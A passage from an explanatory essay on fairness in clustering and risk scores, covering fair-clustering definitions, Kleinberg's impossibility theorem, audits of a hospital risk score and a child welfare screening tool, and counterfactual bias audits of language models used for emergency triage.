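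An organisation that already has a grouping may prefer to repair it. In *Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups*, Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) look for the balanced grouping that changes the fewest pairs. A pair changes if two people who were together are now apart, or the reverse. Moving from the natural grouping to {0, 10} and {1, 2, 11, 12} changes 9 of the 15 pairs. With two colours in equal numbers, a program can find the closest balanced grouping quickly, but with three or more colours the problem is NP-hard.

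Whether balance is worth this drawback depends on what the groups are for. A school may want mixed classes, and it may matter little how much the pupils in a class differ on some measure. If the clusters are clinic districts, balancing them means sending some people to a clinic that isn't their nearest. *Fair Clustering* (2024) warns that fair clustering can cause harm that ordinary clustering would not.

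### Proportional fairness

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that people want a centre near them. If a city builds k parks for n people, any group of n/k people has a claim to one park. A set of centres is proportional if no other possible centre would be closer to every member of a group of at least n/k people than their nearest current centre. The idea comes from economics and requires no list of protected groups, because it covers every group of at least that size.

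With six people and two centres, any three people can object if another location would be closer for all of them. The natural grouping, with centres at 1 and 11, passes because no location would be closer for any three people. All nine balanced groupings fail if we measure each person's distance to the centre of their own cluster. Suppose the clusters are {0, 10}, with its centre at 0, and {1, 2, 11, 12}, with its centre at 2. The three blue people are 10, 9 and 10 away from their centres, and all of them would be closer to a centre at 11. Moving the first centre from 0 to 10 leaves the total distance unchanged and gives the blue person at 10 no reason to object, but the people at 0, 11 and 12 would then all be closer to a centre at 6.

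Proportional fairness can also conflict with k-median. Chen and colleagues describe two dense urban neighbourhoods and a spread-out suburb, each with a third of the population, that must share three parks. In an invented version, three people live at position 0, three at 1, and one each at 100, 110 and 120. The plan with the smallest total distance, 13, gives the suburb two parks and the city one. But if the city's park is at 0, the three people at 1 can object. With parks at 0, 1 and 110, no group can object, but the total distance rises to 20.

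People who live far from everyone else have no claim to a centre under this definition. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, six people share three centres. Two live at one place, two live very close by, and two live alone in remote places. Each of the first two pairs is entitled to its own centre. That leaves one centre for the two remote people, so one of them gets none, however far away they are.

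*Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) makes the opposite complaint, that large groups can get too few centres. If the members of each group all stand at the same point, the condition allows a very large group one of eleven centres and a much smaller group the other ten. The one centre puts everyone in the large group at distance 0, so they cannot object. That seems fine for parks but not for seats on a citizens' panel, where a group's size matters even if all its members agree.

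### A centre nearby, or equal average cost

Jung and colleagues proposed a definition of fairness for individuals in 2020. If n people are to be served by k centres, each person's radius is that of the smallest circle around them that contains n/k people, including themselves. A grouping is fair if everyone has a centre within their radius. The radius represents how far a person can reasonably expect to travel, so people in dense areas can expect a closer centre than people in the countryside.

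This is sometimes impossible, but it is always possible to give everyone a centre within twice their radius. An algorithm can do this by going through the people from smallest radius to largest and placing a centre at anyone who does not yet have one within twice their radius. The circles around any two of these centres cannot overlap, because otherwise the second person would already have had a centre close enough. Each circle contains at least n/k people, so there are at most k centres.

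*A Notion of Individual Fairness for Clustering* (2020) instead calls a grouping fair if everyone is closer, on average, to the people in their own cluster than to those in any other. Such a grouping always exists when people are compared on a single numerical feature, but may not exist with more than one.

The fourth idea is that no protected group should have a higher average cost than another. Taken literally, this allows a grouping that is equally bad for everybody. If both centres for the six people are at 6, red and blue people are both 5 away on average, whereas the natural grouping would put both 2/3 away. Researchers usually avoid this by minimising the cost of the worst-off group, which *UniFair* (2026) calls the social cost. *UniFair* adds a measure of how far people are from the boundary of their cluster, since a small change in the data could move someone near the boundary into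 another cluster.

The table applies the four definitions to the natural grouping and to one of the balanced ones.

| | {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}, centres at 1 and 11 | {0, 10} and {1, 2, 11, 12}, centres at 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| k-median cost | 4 | 30 |
| Balance | 0 | 1 |
| Three people who would all be closer to another centre | None | The blue people |
| People outside their fair radius | None | The blue people |
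| Average distance, red and blue | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.33 and 9.67 |

Here only balance favours the second grouping. In the park example, the other definitions disagree with each other. Each person at 0 or 1 has a radius of 0 because two neighbours are at the same spot, so the nearby-centre rule also requires two parks in the city. But the suburb's average distance is then 6.7, compared with 3.3 if it has two parks, so a planner who minimises the higher of the two areas' averages would give the city only one park.

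Le Quy and colleagues found similar disagreements in real data. On COMPAS, ordinary k-means produced at least one cluster with only white or only non-white defendants, which is the worst possible balance, but it scored best on the researchers' own measure, which compares how well the clusters reflect similarity within each race category. The fairlet method had a balance of 0.42 but scored worse on that measure.

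### How close to proportional a grouping can be

Sometimes no proportional set of centres exists. Chen and colleagues prove this with an example of two towns far apart, each with three people and three possible sites for a centre. Only three centres can be opened in total, so at least one town gets no more than one. The distances are as follows.

| | Site X | Site Y | Site Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
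| Person 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the centre is at X, persons 1 and 2 can both halve their distance to it by moving it to Z. Persons 1 and 3 can do the same by moving it from Z to Y, and persons 2 and 3 by moving it from Y to X. Two people are enough to object here, so every choice of centre leaves a group with grounds to object.

Researchers therefore look for the smallest factor they can always guarantee. Chen and colleagues' method, Greedy Capture, grows a circle around every possible centre at the same speed. When a circle contains n/k people not yet captured, the program opens a centre there and removes those people. Open circles keep growing and capture anyone they reach. No group of n/k people can then find another centre that reduces every member's distance by more than a factor of 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

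To see where this number comes from, suppose a group wants a new centre at y, and its farthest member, Ana, is at distance r from y. The circle around y would have opened by radius r unless another circle had already captured someone in the group, say Ben. Ben is therefore within r of an open centre. If he is at distance tr from y, the move improves his distance by a factor of at most 1/t. Ana can reach Ben's centre via y and Ben, a distance of at most r + tr + r, so the move improves her distance by a factor of at most 2 + t. The smaller of these two factors is largest when they are equal, at t = √2 − 1, where both are 1 + √2.

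*Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited*, by Micha and Shah, showed that the same method achieves a factor of 2 for ordinary straight-line distances. For distances in general, the bounds on the best factor that can always be achieved stayed at 2 and 1 + √2 (about 2.41) for seven years. *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) then raised the lower bound to 2.1508, using a computer search to find a case in which no choice of centres does better. The upper bound has not changed.

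The same three researchers then settled an important special case. *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) proves that a factor of 2 is always achievable when centres can be placed at any person's location. Earlier work had shown that no lower factor can be guaranteed. The result applies to choosing a few members of a population to represent the rest, but not to choosing clinic sites in a city that can build only on certain plots. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol produced the proof. It first failed on the full problem, then solved the version with a single centre, and found the general argument after the researchers gave it that solution as a starting point.

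### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

All these definitions judge a finished grouping. Kleinberg, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, asked what we could reasonably expect of a clustering method, and listed three properties:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number, for instance by switching from kilometres to miles, does not change the groups.
- Richness: for any way of dividing the items, some set of distances makes the method produce it.
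- Consistency: if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

No method has all three properties. By richness, some distances make the method put all six people in one group, and others make it separate red from blue. If we shrink the second set of distances by the same factor until each is smaller than the corresponding distance in the first, the method must still separate the colours, by scale invariance. But we could also get these distances from the first set by moving members of a single group closer together, so by consistency the method must keep everyone in one group.

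Kleinberg shows that any two of the properties are compatible, using single linkage, a method that repeatedly joins the two closest groups. Each of three rules for when to stop joining violates only one property. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates richness. Stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, because a limit of 5 is a different distance in miles than in kilometres. Stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency. k-means and k-median with a fixed k lack richness, and Kleinberg proves that they also lack consistency.

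The theorem is not directly about fairness, and it does not show that every grouping is arbitrary. Consistency is also open to doubt. If the two halves of a cluster each become very tight, splitting the cluster seems sensible, but consistency forbids it. According to *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022), the conflict disappears if we allow such splits and don't require that the method be able to put every item in its own group.

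*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conflict by letting groups contain smaller groups, so a method can report both the cluster and its halves. Infinitely many methods then have suitable versions of all three properties. Their results can differ in detail, but any finite collection of these methods finds the same clusters when those clusters are far enough apart. So when the choice of method seems to matter a great deal, the data may not contain clear groups under the chosen distance.

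### The distance that every definition assumes

Kleinberg's theorem and the fairness definitions all take the distances as given. Chen and colleagues assume a distance between every person and every possible centre. Chierichetti and colleagues assume that the distance depends only on features that are not protected. Multiplying all distances by ten does not change which clusterings are proportionally fair, but multiplying only the differences in income can.

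The example of the six people shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose they also answered a yes-or-no question, and the people at 0 and 10 said no while the other four said yes. Let a different answer add w to the distance between two people. In the natural grouping, the distances from people to their centres now total 4 + 2w, because each cluster contains one person who disagrees with the other two. The total for the balanced grouping {0, 10} and {1, 2, 11, 12} is still 30, which is smaller once w exceeds 13. If w is 100, the balanced grouping has the smallest total of any grouping, and with centres at 5 and 6.5 it satisfies all four definitions. Adding the question and giving it this weight therefore settles the dispute about fairness, even if nobody mentioned fairness when making those choices.

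Critics of fair clustering have mostly questioned things other than the distance measure. *Whither Fair Clustering?* (2020) argues that the field draws on a narrow range of moral principles and ignores what the clusters are for. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* (2025) combines distance and group representation in one formula and says that the affected communities should guide how the two are weighted. This treats the weight as a value judgement, but the choice of distance should be treated as one too.

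Some work uses more than one distance. Cookson, Shah and Yu (2026), in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*, give the example of a teacher who forms groups for class projects. Pupils care about the topic and about who else is in the group, and two close friends may want very different topics. The researchers use separate distances for these two concerns and prove that there is always a grouping within a factor of 3 of proportional fairness. Outside clustering, *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) tested several distance measures in simulated decisions. The choice made little difference to measured individual fairness in hiring, but in fraud detection one measure gave a very different result. Such tests can show whether the choice of distance matters in a given case, but not which distance is right.

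### Comparing many groupings

Analysts can try every reasonable set of choices instead of defending one. Statisticians call this multiverse analysis, which *IPMAN* (2026) describes as testing one hypothesis with every justifiable way of processing and analysing the data. The reason for doing this, according to *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026), is that several options are often defensible at each step, so a single published analysis is only one of many possible ones. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reran a published study in 3,072 ways, and only six reproduced all its findings.

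An analyst could vary the features, weights, number of groups and clustering method, then count how often each pair of people ends up together. A pair that stays together in 95% of the runs is a much safer basis for a decision than one that does so in half. Consensus clustering combines the runs into a single grouping. Chakraborty and colleagues describe two versions. One minimises the total number of pairs on which the combined grouping differs from the runs, and the other minimises its largest difference from any single run. A single grouping is convenient, but it hides where the runs disagreed.

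The counts also depend on which runs the analyst considers reasonable. In the earlier example of three grant applicants, A is grouped with B if the weight given to each child is below 2, and with C if it is above 2. An analyst who tries weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 finds A with B in three of the four runs, while one who tries 1, 3, 4 and 5 finds A with C in three of the four. *IPMAN* points out that the original advocates of multiverse analysis did not intend it to produce a single score or a pass mark, which is a good reason to publish the full list of runs.

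### Checking a claim of fairness

An auditor can check balance by counting, and average cost by simple arithmetic. Proportional fairness is not much harder to check. For each possible centre, the auditor counts the people who would be closer to it than to their current centre, and the grouping fails if any count reaches n/k. Chen and colleagues show that a random sample is enough for an approximate check. The sample size depends mainly on the number of centres, so auditing a large city need not take much longer than auditing a small one.

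Stronger definitions can be much harder to verify. One addresses the complaint about large groups by entitling a group twice as large to twice as many nearby centres. *Check, Please* (He, Vollen and Elkind, 2026) proves that checking this condition is coNP-complete, so no fast general method is likely to exist. The paper proposes a weaker condition that considers only the people closest to each unused centre. A program can check it quickly, and any grouping that passes also comes within a constant factor of a stronger guarantee. Auditors can therefore use it to test the output of ordinary k-means, which most organisations are likely to go on using.

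Le Quy and colleagues report proportionality scores on the census data of 1.00 for k-means and 1.63 for the method designed to be proportional, and they treat the higher score as better. But under the definition they give, a lower factor is a stronger guarantee of proportionality. If the scores are those factors, k-means was the more proportional of the two methods.

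## A hospital risk score that treated equal cost as equal need

Hospitals often rank patients by a single predicted number instead of clustering them by distance, and two patients with the same number count as alike. In the 2010s many US health systems used such scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals wanted to offer them to the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such scores were applied to about 200 million people a year.

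In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the most widely used scores. They had its inputs as well as its output and knew what it predicted, which is rare for outside researchers studying commercial software. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

The software used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for the programme. It referred other patients above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

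At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. With spending as the outcome, the score therefore passed the test that defenders of COMPAS had relied on, which was that people with the same score should have the same outcome.

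Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so equal spending did not mean equal illness. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked to other explanations for the gap, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor. A more accurate forecast of spending would not have helped, because the forecast was already right about who would cost less.

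### What changed with the target

The risk score predicted spending as a proxy for need. Two invented patients show how much that choice matters. Ruth sees her specialists regularly. Maya has two jobs, misses appointments and often ends up in the emergency department. Suppose a program could predict all of the following perfectly.

| Target for the coming year | Ruth | Maya | Who counts as needier |
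|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9,000 | $9,000 | Neither |
| Spending on emergency visits and hospital stays | $2,000 | $6,000 | Maya |
| Active chronic conditions | 3 | 5 | Maya |
| Hospital days the programme would prevent | 4 | 1 | Ruth |

The facts about each woman are the same in every row. If one place is left, a hospital that predicts total spending has no reason to prefer either woman, but each of the other three targets gives a clear answer.

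In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients just above the risk-score cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures how far the original selection was from one based on the number of chronic conditions. New software might not achieve the same increase, because it would have to predict patients' conditions, whereas the simulation used their actual ones.

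They then trained three new models on the same data, again without race, and changed only the target. The table gives results for the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
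| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target but was reasonably good at the others. The choice between them nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but a buyer who compared the models on accuracy might have thought it unimportant. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading products by how well they predicted cost.

Doctors made the final decision for most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the doctors had picked the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions at each level of the score, the figure would have been 26.9%.

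The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without requiring changes to the rest of the software.

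### Choices inside a child welfare score

When someone calls the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report suspected neglect, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, screeners have based this decision partly on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families from 1 to 20. The law requires an investigation if the allegation is abuse or severe neglect, so the score matters mostly in less serious cases. *The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick et al., 2023), an audit published by the American Civil Liberties Union, examined the value judgements in the tool's design.

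The first was the model's target, which is whether a judge will remove the child from home within two years. Gerchick and colleagues object that the model therefore predicts what the authorities will do, and that the score can influence this by leading to an investigation. The original version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that the county's Department of Human Services dropped this second target because new reports were less closely linked to serious abuse, and because reporting was the stage at which Black children were most over-represented.

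Choosing which features to include was another judgement. In the data used to build the model, 27% of reported households with a Black member included someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other households. Gerchick and colleagues retrained the model without these records. Its accuracy, measured as the chance that it ranks a child who was later removed above one who was not, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing mental health and substance use records also made little difference. They also found people whose data matched except for whether the alleged perpetrator had such a record, and those with the record scored up to 3 points higher. This is close to a counterfactual audit, but with real cases. If two models are equally accurate, accuracy is no reason to choose the one that counts a parent's treatment for depression against the family.

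The way scores are grouped also affects which families are investigated. Each score from 1 to 20 represents 5% of the children in the test data, but the screener sees a single result for the whole household, based on the highest-scoring child. Gerchick and colleagues imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the youngest, but the tool labels the family "high risk" because of the oldest child's score. The county then investigates by default, though a supervisor can overrule this.

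Fifteen percent of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of having at least one child who scores that high (1 − 0.85³). Siblings usually resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower, but larger families are still more likely to be labelled high risk. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households and 20% of other households were high risk. Family size did not explain the gap, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

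The county has also changed its thresholds. In 2019 the "low risk" label required a top score below 11 and no child under 12. By 2024 it required a top score of 12 or below and no child under 7. A family with a top score of 12 and an eight-year-old would have had no label in 2019, so the screener would have decided whether to investigate. Under the newer rule the family is labelled "low risk", and the default is not to investigate.

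### The county's reply

The county had not commented on the audit when it appeared, but it has answered many of the same criticisms elsewhere. In 2019 it argued that removal was "reasonably independent" of the child welfare agency, because a judge decides and the parents, child and county all have lawyers. It had also compared the scores with hospital records and found that 0.65% of children with a score of 20 had needed hospital care for self-inflicted injury or attempted suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with a score of 1. The score clearly carries some information about danger to children, but neglect can also mean poor housing or hygiene, which hospital records of injuries are unlikely to capture.

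Ho and Burke (2023) reported in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare* that US Justice Department lawyers were looking into possible discrimination against disabled parents. The county said that disability data were "predictive of the outcomes" and that such parents might need extra support. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, told the ABA Journal (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*) that she knew of no child welfare risk tool, paper or computerized, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use. Her point about common practice is fair, but it doesn't address the finding that the model was about as accurate without the data.

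The county's strongest defence is a comparison with screening before the tool. Allegheny County DHS (2024) notes that screeners without the tool investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. After the county introduced the tool, the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children in the highest-risk cases fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. These figures come from a draft of a study that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) have since published as *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan led the tool's development.

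The smaller gap is good evidence that screeners now treat children with the same score more alike, but not that those children are in equal danger, because the comparison uses the score to decide which cases are alike. The hospital software would also have looked fair on this kind of comparison. Evidence that doesn't depend on the score is more persuasive. In a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, hospital admissions for injury fell by 29% when staff could use it.

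### How researchers now check a target

Researchers have since developed routine questions based on the lesson of the hospital audit. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for health care and first tried out on hospital readmission models, includes a check on whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. It also covers problems with features, such as a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis were significant predictors, though they mostly indicated that a patient used a lot of health care.

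*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method that tests for a distorted target before anyone builds the full model. It compares how a program learns from each group's data under different targets. The researchers tried it on the three targets from the hospital study, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. This sample was enough to identify the least biased target. A hospital could therefore run the check with little data, but it would still have to propose the targets to compare.

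*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical software before use, calls for a measure of need from outside the model's own data, such as a nurse's urgency rating or deaths after discharge. Clinicians must be able to defend it as a measure of need, and it can't be calculated from the target, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict. The model should rank patients in roughly the same order as this measure, with a rank correlation of at least 0.70, where 1 means an identical order. The framework's software warns developers if they use the target itself as the measure of need. A warning like this would have applied to any evaluation that tested cost predictions only against cost.

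*RISED* also covers cases where two measures of need may lead to different verdicts. The developer must then obtain a more independent measure, but the launch does not automatically stop. Nurses' ratings can be biased too, and anyone who audits language models in emergency care must also choose whose judgement of urgency to use as the reference.

### A better target and the definition of need

Evidence can rule out a target once a hospital has said what the score is for. The audit's data showed that total spending is a poor target if the aim is to help the sickest patients, though the same forecast may be exactly right for setting next year's budget. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) makes this distinction for insurers, who can reasonably use predicted spending to set prices but may need a different measure to decide who should receive more care.

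The number of chronic conditions is better than cost for finding sick patients, but using it also involves value judgements. It gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. It also depends on diagnosis, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that poor care and barriers to access leave some groups underdiagnosed. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may therefore have few recorded conditions as well as low costs.

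A score that combines health and cost has to weight one against the other. Suppose Maya's predicted spending were $6,000 instead of $9,000, and the score were the number of conditions plus w times spending in thousands of dollars. Maya would score 5 + 6w and Ruth 3 + 9w, so Ruth would overtake Maya once w exceeded two thirds. The manufacturer's 84% improvement shows that a combined target can remove most of the measured bias, but the right weight still depends on how much the hospital cares about saving money.

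Even a perfect measure of illness would not settle whether the sickest patients should come first. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assumed that those with the greatest needs would benefit most. In the invented example this is false, because the programme would prevent four hospital days for Ruth and only one for Maya, who is sicker. A hospital that wants to prevent as many hospital days as possible should choose Ruth, while one that gives priority to the worst off should choose Maya. Better data could make these estimates more reliable, but the hospital would still have to choose between the two aims.

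In child welfare, people disagree even more about what to measure, and the name given to a score can hide the disagreement. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", although the model predicts removal from home. In 2024 the county was considering whether to show screeners several scores for different outcomes. Screeners could then see when two families had a similar risk of removal but different risks of injury, and someone would have to decide which risk should count for more.

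## Language models sorting emergency patients by urgency

An emergency department has to rank patients within minutes of their arrival. The most common scale in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. Level 1 is for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, and level 2 is for those who are at high risk, confused, or in severe pain or distress. Everyone else is stable, and the nurse sorts them by how many resources they will probably need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.

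The triage scale itself determines which patients count as alike. A patient with pneumonia and one with a kidney infection may both be at level 3 because each needs blood tests and a scan. The scale is also coarse, and in the Boston hospital records used for an audit in *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), 54% of about 407,000 visits were at level 3 and another 34% at level 2. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* points out that small changes among the middle levels can greatly change how long people wait.

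A language model can assign an urgency level from a written description. Young and Matthews' prompt gave the patient's name, age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, history and medicines, and asked for a level with a reason. The model's training, not an explicit instruction, determines how much weight it gives each fact. Nobody can simply look these weights up, so auditors have to infer the criterion from the model's answers. The description leaves out much of what a nurse notices, such as how the patient looks, breathes and walks. Emergency triage systems count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but researchers have mostly tested language models on written cases, not in working departments.

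### What a counterfactual audit assumes

Most of this research uses counterfactual audits, in which a researcher changes one fact about a case and counts how often the model assigns a different urgency level. The researcher treats the two versions as fully alike, so any difference in level counts as unfair. This is a judgement about medicine and ethics that the researcher makes before running any test.

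Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, state this judgement openly. Their prompt lists facts that the model must not use, including race, insurance and housing, but also psychiatric history, earlier emergency visits, recent hospital stays and concerns about safety at home. They accept that some of these facts can be medically relevant, so they call every change in urgency level "counterfactual sensitivity" and speak of potential bias only when the fact behind it should not have mattered. If a child was in hospital for the same complaint three weeks ago, a careful nurse may well want a doctor to see that child sooner, but a model that followed their prompt exactly would ignore the hospital stay.

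Researchers tested ten open models on 352 children's emergency visits, adding one line of context at a time. Qwen2.5-7B changed the urgency level it assigned in 16.0% of these tests, and in 5.3% after the researchers trained it further on triage cases. MedGemma-27B-IT, a model built for medicine, changed the level in 41.2%.

These figures overstate the effect of the added facts, because the researchers compared each answer with the answer to a description that had no added line. Adding that the patient spoke English changed 19.0% of the urgency levels Qwen2.5-7B assigned, and adding that the patient needed an interpreter changed 25.9%. The effect of language is the difference between those two versions. The model raised the urgency level in 17.1% of cases with the interpreter line and 4.8% with the English line.

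A low rate of change is not enough either, because a model that put every child at level 3 would pass any counterfactual audit. Similarly, a college that rejects everyone satisfies individual fairness. To guard against this, Aljohani and colleagues also added facts that should matter. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the retrained model chose a more urgent level in every case.

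### Sex, and answers that vary at random

Young and Matthews made 9,346 pairs of cases from real records, each pair with a female and a male version. They counted how often the two versions received different urgency levels (the "flip rate") and, when they did, which version was rated less urgent. They also ran a "blind" test, removing the name, age and gender from both versions.

| Model | Flip rate | Flips with the woman less urgent, per flip with the man less urgent | Flip rate in the blind test |
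|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because all five exceeded the 5% they had allowed for random variation. The last column casts doubt on this. With the name, age and gender removed and the pronouns made neutral, the two versions of a case should be the same text, so any difference between the answers comes from running the model twice. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their answers on these cases about as often as on cases that differed in gender, or more often. Young and Matthews measured random variation directly only for Gemini, which changed 2 of 499 answers. Aljohani and colleagues were more careful, first running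 every model five times on the same cases and dropping one that gave the same answer each time in only 3.7% of them.

The direction of the flips is better evidence, because random variation should affect women and men equally. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%. For chest pain, the woman's version was rated less urgent in 91 pairs and the man's in 10. Gemini also gave the woman the less urgent level more often, but by a smaller margin. Nemotron's results mainly show that it is too inconsistent to triage any patient.

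DeepSeek would nonetheless have passed the test that defenders of COMPAS relied on. At each urgency level it assigned, the hospital's admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. That test compares different patients who received the same level, whereas a counterfactual audit compares a patient with an otherwise identical imaginary patient. A hospital that ran only the first test would not have found the problem with chest pain.

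Instructions in the prompt did little to help. When the models were told to ignore demographics, Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, but DeepSeek's stayed at 2.12. When told to reason step by step, all five models agreed less with the nurses' levels. Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1, so its levels were of little use for deciding whom to treat first.

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) found a much larger gap with one set of symptoms: persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent young men to the emergency room in 96.7% of runs and young women in 6.7%. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 66.7% and 6.7% of runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 23.3% and 0%. The models tended to diagnose the women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure inside the skull and is linked to women of childbearing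 age. For the men, they kept a growth in the brain among the possible diagnoses. The link between sex and diagnosis is real, but a likely diagnosis is a poor reason to tell someone to wait when a more dangerous one has not been ruled out.

### Race and teams of models

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before answering, hoping that errors will cancel out. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether bias cancels out too. They built teams from five copies of one model (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 or Llama) and varied which members could read one another's answers. The four arrangements ranged from one where every member read all the others' answers to one where each member read only the previous member's answer. The teams judged 120 real emergency cases in versions that differed only in the patient's stated race.

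In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the Black version received a more urgent level on average than the white version. The gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to one patient in 20 moving up one level.

Wang and colleagues regard this as a harm, because emergency staff are scarce and care should depend on what a patient needs. Young and Matthews cite earlier research on human triage that found the opposite, with Black patients rated as less urgent than comparable white patients. Nobody chose the models' skew to correct this human bias, and there is no reason to expect the two to be the same size, which weakens any defence of the skew as a correction.

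Most of the remedies failed. Removing every word about race just before the final decision made almost no difference, because the members' earlier answers already reflected race, for example in a level 2 instead of a level 3. Telling the members to correct their own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. The written explanations did not reveal the problem. In a rerun with two of the models, Wang and colleagues checked 1,983 explanations from cases where the versions received different levels, and none mentioned race.

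Two remedies worked better. Removing race before any member read the case closes the gap automatically, and it left accuracy about the same. The other remedy gave each member a version of the case with a different race for the patient, so that the differences could cancel out in discussion. This reduced the gap between members by 67% to 94% when everyone read everything, but in the most restricted arrangement it failed for all five models and widened the gap for three. Removing race is simpler and seems preferable, at least where race has no medical bearing on the case.

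### Patients who looked equally sick

UT Southwestern Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how researchers there judged three open-source models' choices by what later happened to patients. They took records from two university hospitals and paired patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. The models had to choose which patient in each pair to prioritise. Given neutral clinical information, all three picked the patient who later deteriorated far more often than chance would predict. The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary and checked whether the model switched to the other patient.

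*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of patient detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches in every model and data set, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history caused them in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance had no consistent harmful effect.

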